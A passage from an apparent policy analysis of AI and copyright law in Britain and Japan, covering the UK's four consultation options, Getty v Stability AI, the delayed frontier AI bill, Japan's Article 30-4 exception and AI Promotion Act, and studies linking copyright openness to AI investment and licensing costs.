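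According to the government's impact assessment, the two industries also made opposite predictions about the exception. Many copyright owners thought opting out would be so difficult that developers would get most works anyway. Many developers, including small ones, thought so many owners would opt out that too little data would remain. The EU had had a similar rule for years, but the government still found it hard to tell who was right.

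### The fight in the Lords

The government had a large majority in the House of Commons but not in the Lords. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits as an independent peer, proposed amending an unrelated data bill to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used, so that owners could enforce their existing rights. In May 2025 the Lords backed a version of this by 272 votes to 125. The Commons removed it, and the Lords sent back new versions until June. Ministers said they wanted to deal with AI and copyright as a whole after studying the consultation responses.

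That spring, Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had recently left a senior job at Meta, predicted that if Britain alone made developers ask permission before training, it would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight".

When Clegg gave this warning, British law already required permission for most commercial AI training in the country. Yet the AI sector's output had more than doubled in a year, to £12 billion in 2024. His warning makes more sense if he meant a rule covering every model sold in Britain, wherever the developer trained it. Kidron's amendments were about disclosure and would not have created a new duty to ask permission.

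The peers eventually gave way. In return, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish a report on AI and copyright and an assessment of the economic impact of its options. The government published both on 18 March 2026. It no longer had a preferred option and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would meet its objectives.

### Four options and no price

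The impact assessment compares the four options from the consultation.

| Option | Expected effect on AI developers | Expected effect on copyright owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Training general-purpose models in Britain stays difficult | Licensing keeps growing, mostly for large owners |
| 1. Licences in all cases, even for models trained abroad and sold in Britain | Higher costs, and some foreign developers may delay products or leave | More licensing income, unless developers leave |
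| 2. Broad exception with no opt-out | The largest boost | Less licensing income and less reason to invest |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out | A smaller boost than option 2 | Uncertain |

The government put no money values on any of the options. It estimated that the AI sector would contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion to the economy in 2030, but that range only shows what happens if the sector grows by between 10 and 40 per cent a year. Those rates were loosely based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones, and the sector actually grew by 79 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. The government could have assumed that a broad exception would add 5 per cent to its estimate, but with such a wide range, the resulting value would have depended more on that assumption than on any effect of copyright.

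The refusal to give a total was awkward for ministers, who had preferred option 3 for over a year without knowing what it was worth. But a made-up total would have been less honest, and lobbyists would have quoted it for years.

The effect of British law depends on what other countries do, so the government compared each option with two possible futures. In the first, developers can keep training on public web pages in permissive countries without paying. A British exception then changes little, and copyright owners lose little from it, because the largest developers already use the same pages elsewhere.

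In the second scenario, foreign courts or better blocking software force developers to buy more licences. A broad exception would then make Britain unusually attractive to them, but it would also cost British authors much more. So the competitiveness argument for an exception is strongest if American copyright owners win their lawsuits. OpenAI and the White House, by contrast, have argued that American law must stay permissive because other countries' laws are permissive too.

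The government also expected foreign companies to gain most of what British copyright owners would lose under a broad exception. It counted about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 for content from groups based in Britain, all with American buyers. Letting those buyers copy for free might attract some of them to Britain, but the country would lose export income from licensing.

Supporters of copyright owners often compare the creative industries' £146 billion of annual output with the AI sector's £12 billion. The comparison is unfair because the creative total includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that includes many AI companies. Without that category, the total is £84 billion, still seven times the AI sector's output. But the relative size of two industries doesn't show how much a change in copyright law would help or hurt either.

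### Does copyright keep training out of Britain?

The impact assessment largely supports the developers' position on general-purpose models. The government knew of no frontier model training in British data centres. It wrote in one passage that current law "effectively prohibits" training foundation models in the UK, and elsewhere, more cautiously, that the law is likely to restrict it.

The government also cited figures from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models. Companies based in Britain developed about 11 per cent of these models in 2010–14, about 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025.

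This decline is real, but it is poor evidence against copyright law. The one significant change to the law over that period, the 2014 research exception, made it looser. The existing rules may have become a greater obstacle as models came to need far more text, but models also came to need far more computing power and electricity, and the government named both as possible causes of the decline. The zero for 2025 presumably leaves out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company and has trained its frontier models abroad.

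DeepMind also shows that a company can develop models in one country and train them in another. British copyright law applies to training in Britain, but an engineer in London can design a model without copying any copyrighted works. The government estimated that this kind of frontier development contributed about £2 billion to the British economy in 2024, apparently without any frontier training in the country. Attracting the training as well would bring investment in data centres, but these employ few people once they are running.

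The government thought a frontier model could "in theory" be trained in Britain under a broad copyright exception (option 2), but that the country would also have to remove other barriers, such as its energy costs. It cited studies linking looser copyright law to more research spending and AI investment, but noted that one of them, by a trade group, had not shown causation.

A large American developer can avoid British law by training its models elsewhere. A small British company that adapts an existing model to, say, medical records may find it hard to move that work abroad, and would then have to comply. The government thought this disadvantage was plausible but wanted more evidence, and it has commissioned a study of such companies.

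### Start-ups and customers

A Tech Nation survey gives the relocation claim some support, as about one in three British AI start-ups said they were considering a move. The main reasons were better funding and a larger market, each cited by over 25 per cent. Just over 10 per cent cited the regulatory environment, which covers much more than copyright. A new copyright exception would not help founders who want to be near American investors.

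Most of the economic benefit the government hopes for would come from businesses using AI. Using an OECD estimate of AI's effect on productivity, the government calculated that business use could add £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030, more than it expects from the AI sector itself. A quarter of British firms used some form of AI in January 2026, up from 16 per cent a year earlier, with no change in copyright law.

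Only about 1 per cent of firms told the Office for National Statistics that copyright risk was delaying or preventing their use of AI. About 3 per cent of all firms saw regulation as a barrier, and 37 per cent of those named copyright. In a different government survey, 28 per cent of businesses said that regulation was preventing adoption, so the wording of the question evidently matters a lot. But the 28 per cent figure included data protection and other rules, and the main obstacles businesses reported in that survey were seeing no need for AI and lacking the skills.

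Copyright may matter more to the minority of companies that analyse data themselves. In a survey funded by Microsoft, 19 per cent of firms did some text and data mining, and 39 per cent of those said legal risks were a barrier to using more AI. The survey did not separate copyright from other legal risks. A rule that 99 per cent of firms don't notice could still stop a few firms from building something valuable.

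Option 1 could affect far more businesses, because foreign developers might withdraw their models instead of buying licences. Their decision would depend on how licence fees compare with what they earn in Britain, and the government had little evidence on that. It noted that the world market for training data was worth about £2.2 billion in 2024, roughly 1 per cent of AI investment. But that market is small partly because developers take so much data without paying, so its size is a poor measure of what full licensing would cost.

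The impact assessment also warns that option 1 could drive development out of Britain. But as with the EU's Recital 106, a company that moved to Texas would still have to follow the rule unless it gave up its British customers. Some companies might give them up, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Stability AI is a London company whose Stable Diffusion model generates images from text. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued it in the High Court for copying millions of them. Getty had to drop its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. Getty also dropped its claim about the images Stable Diffusion produced, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

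This left a claim about imports. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article that would have infringed copyright if made in the UK. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument. She accepted that an article could be intangible, like software, but held that a model which doesn't store the photographs is not a copy of them.

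Gringras and Righini (2025), in *Sidley Discusses the UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, concluded that companies that train models outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it". According to Mondaq, the judge in the case had her order record that the court had not decided whether training in Britain without a licence is lawful.

Developers can use the ruling to support the competitiveness argument, because a company can move training out of Britain and still offer the model there without paying British photographers. Stability, a British company, trained its model abroad, although it may have done so for the computing power.

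The same ruling weakens the access claim. If British businesses can lawfully import models trained elsewhere, the current law doesn't stop them from using foreign AI. The law may reduce AI training in Britain, but it poses little risk to the larger gain from adopting AI.

Lewis Silkin warned that a victory for Getty could have made every generative model trained on unlicensed works an infringing copy when someone downloaded it in the UK. That would have harmed open models, and the British companies that build on them, more than chatbots, because a chatbot's developer can keep the model on a server abroad and send only the answers to Britain.

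The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Getty wins, Britain will have part of option 1 without a vote in Parliament.

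### The frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing into law and to make the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, independent. Developers voluntarily give the institute access to frontier models, often before release, so that it can test them for dangerous abilities.

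In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers were delaying the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and because they feared a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Earlier that month Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, although the government gave its own reasons for refusing.

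By June there was a different explanation for the delay, which was that Kyle wanted a larger bill that would also settle the copyright dispute. That meant waiting until at least 2026. Both explanations may be true, but combining a fairly popular safety bill with the most bitter dispute in his department was likely to delay it regardless of the US government's position.

In September 2026 the government, by then under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded more willing to legislate. A spokesperson said that nobody should assume existing law would "always be sufficient", according to *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, which suggests that the delay was partly ordinary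 indecision.

In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The proposal makes it unlikely that the government is simply afraid of annoying American companies.

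### Reynolds and access to frontier models

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law in a BBC interview. He said that no country could pass one alone, and warned that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that Reynolds opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm.

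His remarks are the clearest evidence that the competitiveness argument is now holding back the law, because he made them publicly as a minister. They are weaker evidence about the 2025 delay because other people were in charge then, and the Guardian's sources at that time were anonymous.

The EU's experience does not support his prediction, since the British government itself had noted in March that developers had not withdrawn over the EU's transparency duties. Reynolds could fairly answer that developers might well put up with more to sell in the EU's much larger market, and that compulsory independent testing before release would be a heavier burden. But a British law that copied the EU's duties would cost the same developers very little extra. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

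Constantin also reports a narrower worry among officials, who fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. This is more plausible than a developer abandoning its British customers, because the developer loses no sales by refusing to show the institute an unreleased model. But it is an odd reason not to pass a law, since a legal duty to provide models for testing would end the institute's dependence on the companies' goodwill. That duty would be difficult to enforce, however. If an American company refused, Britain's main sanction would be to ban the model, and the government itself would then be cutting off the access that Reynolds wants to protect.

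## Japan's copyright exception and light AI law

Japan acted on the competitiveness argument early. It allowed commercial text and data mining in 2009, widened the exception in 2018 without giving copyright owners an opt-out, and passed an AI law with no penalties in 2025. Japanese companies still don't build frontier models, so a permissive copyright law is evidently not enough to make a country a leader in AI. It is much harder to tell whether Japan would have done worse without that law.

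### Search engines and the 2009 exception

The government's outline of the broad 2009 amendment, *著作権法の一部を改正する法律の概要*, begins with the complaint that Japanese internet businesses lagged behind those of other countries. Its main example was search engines, which have to copy web pages. Critics had warned that this copying might infringe copyright, so companies couldn't put their servers in Japan. This was an early relocation claim. The Diet, Japan's parliament, responded with an exception for search engines that let copyright owners opt out.

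Article 47-7, the exception for data analysis, was a smaller part of the package. It let people copy works as far as necessary for a computer to extract words, sounds or images and compare or classify them. The government argued that analysis technology was essential to an information society and that analysis did not exploit individual works, so copyright should not cover it. The government also expected the change to help research in sociology, linguistics and speech recognition. The exception did not cover databases made for analysis, such as newspapers' paid databases. Competitiveness was a reason for the whole package, but the government justified Article 47-7 mostly by what copyright is supposed to protect.

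Some people went further and blamed copyright law for Google's dominance of Japanese search. Takuya Akiyama, a former copyright official who worked on both reforms, calls this the "search engine tragedy" theory. In his lecture on how the 2018 law was made, *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程* (2019), he says a government advisory council later examined the evidence and was not persuaded. In 2010, the year the new exceptions took effect, Yahoo Japan switched to Google's search engine. Defenders of the theory can reply that the law changed too late, when Google was already far ahead.

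### Why Japan widened the exception in 2018

According to Akiyama, Article 47-7 had two weaknesses for AI developers. It covered "statistical" analysis, and some people worried that the term excluded deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. It also didn't clearly allow one company to share its training data with another.

The competitiveness argument appears in the preparations for the new law. In March 2017 a government committee published a report on data and AI whose subtitle referred to strengthening industrial competitiveness. Kantei's *ＡＩ生成物と著作権について* (2023), a briefing from the prime minister's office, shows that the committee wanted to consider an exception for sharing training data to promote AI development in Japan.

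But officials also asked the public what the law was preventing, and received 112 requests in July 2015. Maeda (2019), in *柔軟な権利制限規定について*, lists the requests they gave priority, which included search services, information analysis and the reverse engineering of software. Officials also surveyed listed companies. About 80 per cent said they would start a new business only if they were certain, or almost certain, that it was legal. Only about 20 per cent thought they could use an open-ended exception like American fair use.

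The advisory council concluded that fair use would bring Japan little benefit and would encourage infringement and lawsuits. Japanese companies also wanted more certainty than fair use offers. Japan therefore rejected fair use, which OpenAI now says America needs to stay ahead.

The upper house passed the bill on 18 May 2018, according to *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* (2018). Its committee had heard from outside witnesses three days earlier. Akiyama recalls that a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, told the committee that month that the bill was the best option and would strongly support innovation. European lobbyists said in 2018 that Chinese competition had prompted the reform, but Akiyama's half-hour lecture compares Japan with the United States and doesn't mention China. Although such a short lecture may leave things out, this suggests that the lobbyists exaggerated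 China's role.

### The non-enjoyment test

Article 30-4, which replaced Article 47-7, lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* explains that enjoyment means satisfying the intellectual or emotional desires that lead people to read, watch or listen to a work. A program that measures which words tend to follow which in a novel does not enjoy it in this sense, and the law lists data analysis as an example of use without enjoyment.

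Whether the exception applies depends more on the purpose of the copying than on the type of work. SOFTIC, a software research foundation, lists examples from the copyright agency's guidance, including one in which a company may copy photographs of a place to extract the information it needs for a 3D model of that place. But the Cabinet Office says the exception does not apply if the company wants viewers to recognize the distinctive creative features of the original photographs, because it then also intends people to enjoy them.

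According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide written by a Tokyo law firm, companies can rely on Article 30-4 for commercial purposes and give their datasets to other developers. Copyright owners cannot opt out. Developers do not need lawful access to the works, but those that knowingly collect data from pirate sites are more likely to be liable if their models later produce infringing material. This is more generous to developers than the American ruling that exposed Anthropic to a trial over its pirated books.

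The exception's main limit is that it does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the type of work and how the developer uses it. The clearest example is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis, which the 2009 law also excluded.

### The General Understanding

When generative AI became popular, some people abroad thought Japan had sacrificed copyright owners to win the AI race. Stephens (2024), in *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training*, calls this misinformation and traces it to Article 30-4. In March 2024, after the public had sent nearly 25,000 comments on a draft, a subcommittee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs' advisory council published its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright". The subcommittee states at the start that the document is not legally binding.

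Its most important clarification is that a developer loses the exception if it wants people to enjoy the works, even if it also wants to analyse them. This could affect a developer that further trains an existing image model on one manga artist's drawings.

- If the developer wants new pictures in the artist's style that don't reproduce the creative expression in any of the drawings, most of the subcommittee thought that the exception applies, because copyright does not protect style.
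- If the developer wants the model to reproduce all or part of the original drawings, the exception does not apply and the developer needs permission.

Some subcommittee members disagreed about the style example. They thought a flood of imitations could unreasonably harm the artist even if none of them copied a drawing, which is close to the market dilution theory that the US Copyright Office endorsed. Ueno, a law professor who sat on the subcommittee, rejects their view in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* because copyright does not protect an artist from that kind of competition. He also worries that it would discourage developers from building specialized models. Ueno has promoted Japan as a "machine-learning paradise" since 2016. He also got his colleagues to soften a passage about models that often reproduce their training data. The final version counts such reproduction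 as evidence of an enjoyment purpose only if it happens "remarkably" often.

The subcommittee also gave news publishers some protection. If a newspaper sells access to a database of its articles for analysis, a developer that scrapes the same articles from its website to avoid paying may fall outside the exception. Getting around a publisher's block on AI crawlers may also be unlawful if the publisher's past business suggests that it plans to sell such a database, though a robots.txt file is not an opt-out by itself. Ueno stresses that the developer would infringe copyright in the database, not in each article. The protection does little for publishers that have no such database to sell.

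Industry groups mentioned competition when they commented on the draft. JEITA, which represents electronics companies, wrote that developers worldwide were racing to build generative AI. JANE (2024), an association of internet businesses, wanted Japan to make full use of Article 30-4 but added that competitive AI also needs creators to keep producing good work. Scholars at Meiji University's intellectual property institute objected that the draft went too far into hypothetical disputes that courts should decide.

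### Newspapers and anime studios

In 2025 the Yomiuri newspaper group sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, in Tokyo, and the Asahi and Nikkei newspapers brought a joint suit. According to Chambers, the publishers allege that Perplexity copied and displayed their articles, including ones behind paywalls, and ignored robots.txt. The cases were still pending in September 2026 and are the first to test the proviso in a dispute of this kind.

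The judges could rule for the newspapers without restricting AI training much, because the dispute is about a service that finds articles and uses them to answer questions. Such a service competes more directly with a newspaper than a model trained on its archive does. The publishers have also claimed unfair competition. In 2005 a Japanese court ordered a company to pay damages for repeatedly copying another company's news headlines, even though the court found that copyright did not protect them.

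In October 2025 the Content Overseas Distribution Association, which includes Studio Ghibli, Bandai Namco and Square Enix, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works without permission to train the Sora 2 video generator. It said that Sora 2's videos closely resembled Japanese works and that copying during training might therefore be infringement. It also objected to OpenAI's offer of an opt-out, arguing that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance.

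The association has a strong complaint about videos that show its members' characters. Its complaint about training is harder to win under Article 30-4, because it would probably have to show that OpenAI intended the model to reproduce its members' works. Japanese law may not apply to the training if OpenAI did the copying in the United States. In that case, repealing Article 30-4 would do little to stop such training.

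### A law without penalties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled that it preferred strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law that the Diet approved on 28 May 2025 takes a very different approach, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls "innovation-first".

Japan's legislators wrote the competitiveness argument into law. Article 3 of the AI Promotion Act (2025), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, says policy should preserve Japan's ability to develop AI and make its AI industries more competitive internationally. The same article acknowledges that misuse of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice, but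 it cannot fine anyone under the act. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* says Japan aims to be the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

Guidance may still change what companies do, since Japanese companies generally take non-binding rules seriously, according to Chambers. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the act should also apply to foreign companies, so OpenAI would get the same light treatment as a Japanese developer. The policy might attract foreign companies or speed up the use of AI, but it gives Japanese developers no advantage over American ones in Japan.

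Japan made two further changes in 2026, one that loosened its rules and one that tightened them. In July the Diet amended the privacy law so that companies can, under certain conditions, pool personal data for AI development that counts as statistical processing. Previously, a developer that matched data from several companies needed consent from everyone whose data it used. The amendment will take effect within two years of its publication.

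In August the Cabinet Office published a voluntary code for companies that develop generative AI or offer services based on it. The code asks them to describe their training data publicly, respect paywalls and robots.txt, and tell copyright owners who are preparing to sue whether their works are in the data. A company that accepts the code must follow each principle or explain why it doesn't. Chambers points out that the code can call for more public disclosure than the EU's AI Act does. Japan has kept its copyright exception. It now also asks developers to respect something like the European opt-out, but unlike in Europe, they can refuse without breaking the law.

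### How Japan has done

Japan has several companies that build language models, including NTT, Preferred Networks and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, but none is at the frontier. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and none from Japan. It put private AI investment in Japan at about $0.7 billion in 2023, or about 1 per cent of the American total of $67 billion. Japan's economy is about 15 per cent as large as that of the United States.

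Japanese people have also been slow to use AI. In a survey for the communications ministry, only 9 per cent had used generative AI in fiscal 2023, compared with 46 per cent of Americans. A year later the Japanese figure had risen to 27 per cent, while the copyright exception stayed the same. Comparing adoption before and after 2018 would not show much, because government surveys at that time asked companies about AI and internet-connected devices together, and the products most people now use did not exist. According to the OECD, Japan passed the 2025 law partly because of delays in developing and using AI there.

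OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024, and Anthropic followed in 2025. OpenAI cited Japan's leadership in technology, its "culture of service" and a community that embraces innovation. It did not give copyright law as a reason, but companies tend to flatter their hosts in such announcements, and both may have had legal reasons that they didn't mention. Even so, a company can sell to Japanese customers from a Tokyo office and still train its models in America, so these openings are poor evidence that the exception attracted training.

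This record is strong evidence against the claim that a permissive copyright law is sufficient. Japan has had such a law for longer than any other country, and its exception has been broader than the EU's or Britain's since Article 30-4 took effect in 2019. If legal permission were the main thing developers lacked, we would expect some to have moved their training to Japan.

The record doesn't show that the exception is useless, because Japan might have had even fewer developers without it. Developers also need investment, computing power and engineers, which copyright law cannot supply. Comparing many countries can separate these causes better than studying one country's history. The exception may also have helped businesses that a count of notable models leaves out, such as plagiarism checkers and search services, which were among the uses the 2018 reform was meant to make easier.

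American developers may also have ignored the exception because, like the one Britain considered, it offers them little while they can rely on fair use at home. If American judges started to require licences, that would be a better test of whether Japan's law attracts developers.

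## Do looser copyright rules bring more AI investment?

Countries with looser copyright rules tend to have more AI research, patents and start-ups. None of the studies usually cited for this shows that copyright law is the reason, and the most relevant one was written by an economist who thinks developers should pay for training data. How much they would have to pay is unknown. Developers currently spend very little on data, but they pay for only a very small share of what they use.

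### Fair use and electronics companies

The British government's impact assessment on copyright and AI cited three studies that link looser copyright to innovation or investment. The oldest is *R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector*, by Palmedo (2017) of American University. It covers companies that make computers, phones, semiconductors and other electronics, and uses at least 960 observations of their research spending for each year from 2000 to 2014. Seven of the companies' home countries had fair use or adopted it during the period: the United States, the Philippines, Singapore, Israel, Taiwan, Malaysia and South Korea.

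He estimated that a company would spend 5.25 per cent more on research if its home country adopted fair use. When he excluded American companies, the estimate was 6.16 per cent. He allowed for each company's size and income, national wealth, worldwide changes from year to year, and permanent differences between countries.

That last adjustment makes the study better than a simple ranking, because the estimate comes from countries that changed their law, such as Singapore in 2006. The United States had fair use throughout, so its long-standing lead in computing can't explain the result. But only a few countries changed their law, and if one of them also cut taxes on research that year, the tax cut's effect would be counted as an effect of copyright law. With so few changes, the margin of error is probably also larger than it looks.

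The bigger problem with using the study as evidence about AI is that Palmedo expected fair use to help electronics companies through their customers, who buy more recorders and phones if they may copy films and music with them, whereas AI developers do the copying themselves. The data also end years before ChatGPT was released. Palmedo found that countries with fair use received more technology patents too, but this result was statistically weaker.

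His paper names no funder. In a related working paper, Flynn and Palmedo (2017) disclosed that Google had given money to the university programme that published both papers. They said funders had not influenced the findings.

Palmedo also describes two earlier studies that compared what happened before and after a legal change. Josh Lerner studied a 2008 American ruling that let companies store customers' recordings remotely. Comparing American and European cloud computing companies, he estimated that the ruling brought the American ones an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of venture capital over two and a half years. But the financial crisis fell in the same period, and the two markets may have recovered at different speeds. Roya Ghafele and Benjamin Gibert found that Singapore's makers of copying technology grew faster than other local industries after the country adopted fair use. This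 comparison rules out a general boom in Singapore as the explanation, but not a worldwide boom in electronics.

The evidence on academic research is more relevant to text and data mining (TDM), because scholars use software to search large numbers of articles. In *The User Rights Database*, Flynn and Palmedo scored countries by how open their copyright exceptions were. Researchers in countries with more open exceptions published more, and more of their work was of high quality. Canada's International Development Research Centre helped fund the project. But countries with good universities may simply be more likely to write such exceptions, perhaps because their universities ask for them.

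Some associations in this literature are too large to believe as effects of copyright alone. Project DISCO, a blog run by the trade group CCIA, highlighted a finding that one extra point of openness was associated with 50 to 70 per cent more revenue. If openness caused that increase, a modest copyright reform would help technology companies more than almost anything else a government could do. The economist George Ford criticized Flynn and Palmedo's work in "The Vanishing Benefits of Fair Use", which the South African publishing organizations PASA and DALRO reprinted in their *Supplementary Submission On 'Fair Use'* (2021).

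### Peukert's comparison of countries

Christian Peukert (2025), an economist at the University of Lausanne, studied AI directly in *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. He compared AI research papers, open-source projects, patents and new companies across countries worldwide. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he reported that countries with permissive copyright rules produced 38 per cent more AI patents and 32 per cent more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones, after allowing for income, population and research spending.

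Those adjustments leave out venture capital, computing power and the number of trained engineers, all of which could explain much of the difference. A large technology industry may also lead a country to adopt a copyright exception, because more companies lobby for one.

Peukert's grouping of the countries is also a problem. He put Britain in the most permissive group, with the United States and Japan, and most EU countries in the middle one. But British law is stricter than the EU's on commercial text and data mining. Britain had nearly 6,000 AI companies in 2024, and if it belongs in a stricter group, those companies are evidence against the theory.

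The third study, by CCIA itself, found that AI investment intensity was higher in countries with flexible copyright rules than in similarly developed countries with stricter ones. The impact assessment added that this did not imply causation.

Commentators are often less careful. CEPA's *Europe's Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions* describes the investment gap between America and Europe as a visible consequence of Europe's restrictions on data. American private investors put more than €101 billion into AI in 2024, compared with €18 billion in Europe. But Britain has the largest AI sector in Europe and is the world's third-largest destination for AI investment, even though it has no copyright exception for commercial text and data mining. If copyright rules determined where investment went, France and Germany, which do have such an exception, should be ahead of Britain.

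Defenders of the argument can reply that a company may raise money in London and train its models somewhere else. Onward's *Permission to Learn* cites Stability AI, which says all its training takes place outside Britain. The think tank takes this as a bad sign for Britain's AI ambitions. The reply is fair, but it undermines CCIA's study too. If investment and training can happen in different countries, investment figures don't measure where training happens, which is what copyright law affects most directly.

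Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026) compared Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Countries with clearer and more flexible rules tended to do better, especially in AI research, but the consultancy said that copyright was only one component of success. Seven countries as different as Singapore and India are too few to separate the effect of copyright from that of wealth. The firm's article *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* also cites the figures of 38 and 32 per cent, so Oxford Economics and Peukert are not two independent confirmations.

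A better test would compare EU member states, which wrote the 2019 exception into national law at different times. An economist could check whether AI training or new companies increased first in the countries that acted first. Even that would be difficult, because investors knew the change was coming.

### The dispute over three British models

Lobbyists in Britain wanted to estimate the economic value of a commercial copyright exception, and three groups tried to model it: Public First for Microsoft, Europe Economics for CCIA, and the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. In March 2026 the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum criticized all three models in a review for three publishing organizations. One of these organizations, the News Media Association, summarized the review's findings in *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics'* (2026).

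The reviewers made four main objections to the models. The models treated copyright as the main thing holding AI back, and neglected skills, energy and computing power. They left out losses to publishers, musicians and other copyright owners. They assumed that licensing could not grow to meet demand. None of them showed that the country as a whole would gain.

Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) shows how such a model works. The consultants expected $320 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2025. Britain's usual 2 per cent share would be $6.4 billion, of which $4.3 billion would depend on text and data mining (TDM). They assumed that Britain would keep its share with a commercial exception, and that without one the mining-dependent investment would either stop growing or shrink, leaving it at $1.9–3.2 billion. The difference is $1.1–2.4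 billion, or 17–38 per cent of the $6.4 billion total.

Europe Economics assumed that an exception brings investment and then calculated how much, so its calculation can't show whether the assumption is true. The assumption rests partly on a survey of 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI industry. Two thirds said projects would have to take place abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and Britain did not, though only a quarter said "many" would. The respondents know the industry, but most would benefit from the exception. The model's date is also odd, because it came out in June 2025, when almost half the year it covered was over and no new law could have changed what investors had already done.

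Matthew Sinclair, an economist at CCIA, replied in *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), on the day the publishers announced the review. He said that the models were only meant to estimate particular effects, and that adding up all the costs and benefits was the government's job. That is reasonable, but it means that a figure for extra investment is a poor reason on its own to change the law. He also said that the Public First and Europe Economics models accounted for energy costs and similar obstacles, because they started from actual activity in Britain, which already reflects those obstacles.

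Sinclair was less convincing about the Centre for British Progress, whose model, he acknowledged, "assumes removal of other capability constraints" on investment. Copyright is bound to look important in a model that assumes Britain has fixed its energy prices and its shortage of computing power. He defended the assumption because the government had promised to remove those barriers, but it had not yet done so.

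CCIA's reply also slightly misstates its own study's main result. Sinclair wrote that investment dependent on mining would be 17–38 per cent lower, but that range is for all AI investment. For the part that depends on mining, the study's figures imply a fall of 26–56 per cent.

The reviewers thought the claim that lacking a copyright exception drives investment away contradicted the fact that Britain had attracted plenty without one. Sinclair answered that investors look ahead, and did not yet know whether Britain meant to be permanently stricter than its competitors. But the British AI sector kept growing fast after the government dropped its first proposed exception. This suggests that investors were not very worried, though it doesn't prove that copyright doesn't matter, because AI was booming everywhere.

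Sinclair's best argument was that a copyright exception and a licensing market can exist together. He pointed out that every deal the reviewers cited involved at least one American organization, and American developers already rely on fair use. Developers still pay for material they can't get from the open web. However, some American developers may be paying partly to avoid lawsuits, and a clear exception would remove that reason to pay.

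The EU has a model of this kind too. *The TDM Equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen), a study of commercial text and data mining commissioned by CCIA's European branch and Google, puts the economic potential of generative AI in the EU at €1.65 trillion a year, of which €1.2 trillion would come from businesses adopting it. Most of the total doesn't depend on European developers being free to copy European works, because a bakery in Lyon can use a chatbot trained in Texas.

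### What licensing would cost

According to the impact assessment, the world market for training data was worth £2.2 billion in 2024, equal to about 1 per cent of the £197 billion invested in AI. Copyright owners can use this comparison to argue that developers could easily afford to pay more, but the £2.2 billion only measures what developers pay now.

The cost of licensing everything depends on how much of the material developers already pay for, which nobody knows. The table shows the total if the rest cost as much, on average, as the part they pay for today.

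| Share of material already paid for | Cost of paying for all of it | Share of 2024 AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | £4.4 billion | 2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | £22 billion | 11 per cent |
| 2 per cent | £110 billion | 56 per cent |

The last row is probably too high, because developers buy the most valuable material first and an old blog post is worth much less than a newspaper archive. But the totals leave out the cost of finding owners. If a web page is worth a penny and it costs £5 to identify and pay its author, nearly all the money goes on administration. The £197 billion also includes investment in companies that never train a model, so the burden on those that do would be heavier than the percentages show.

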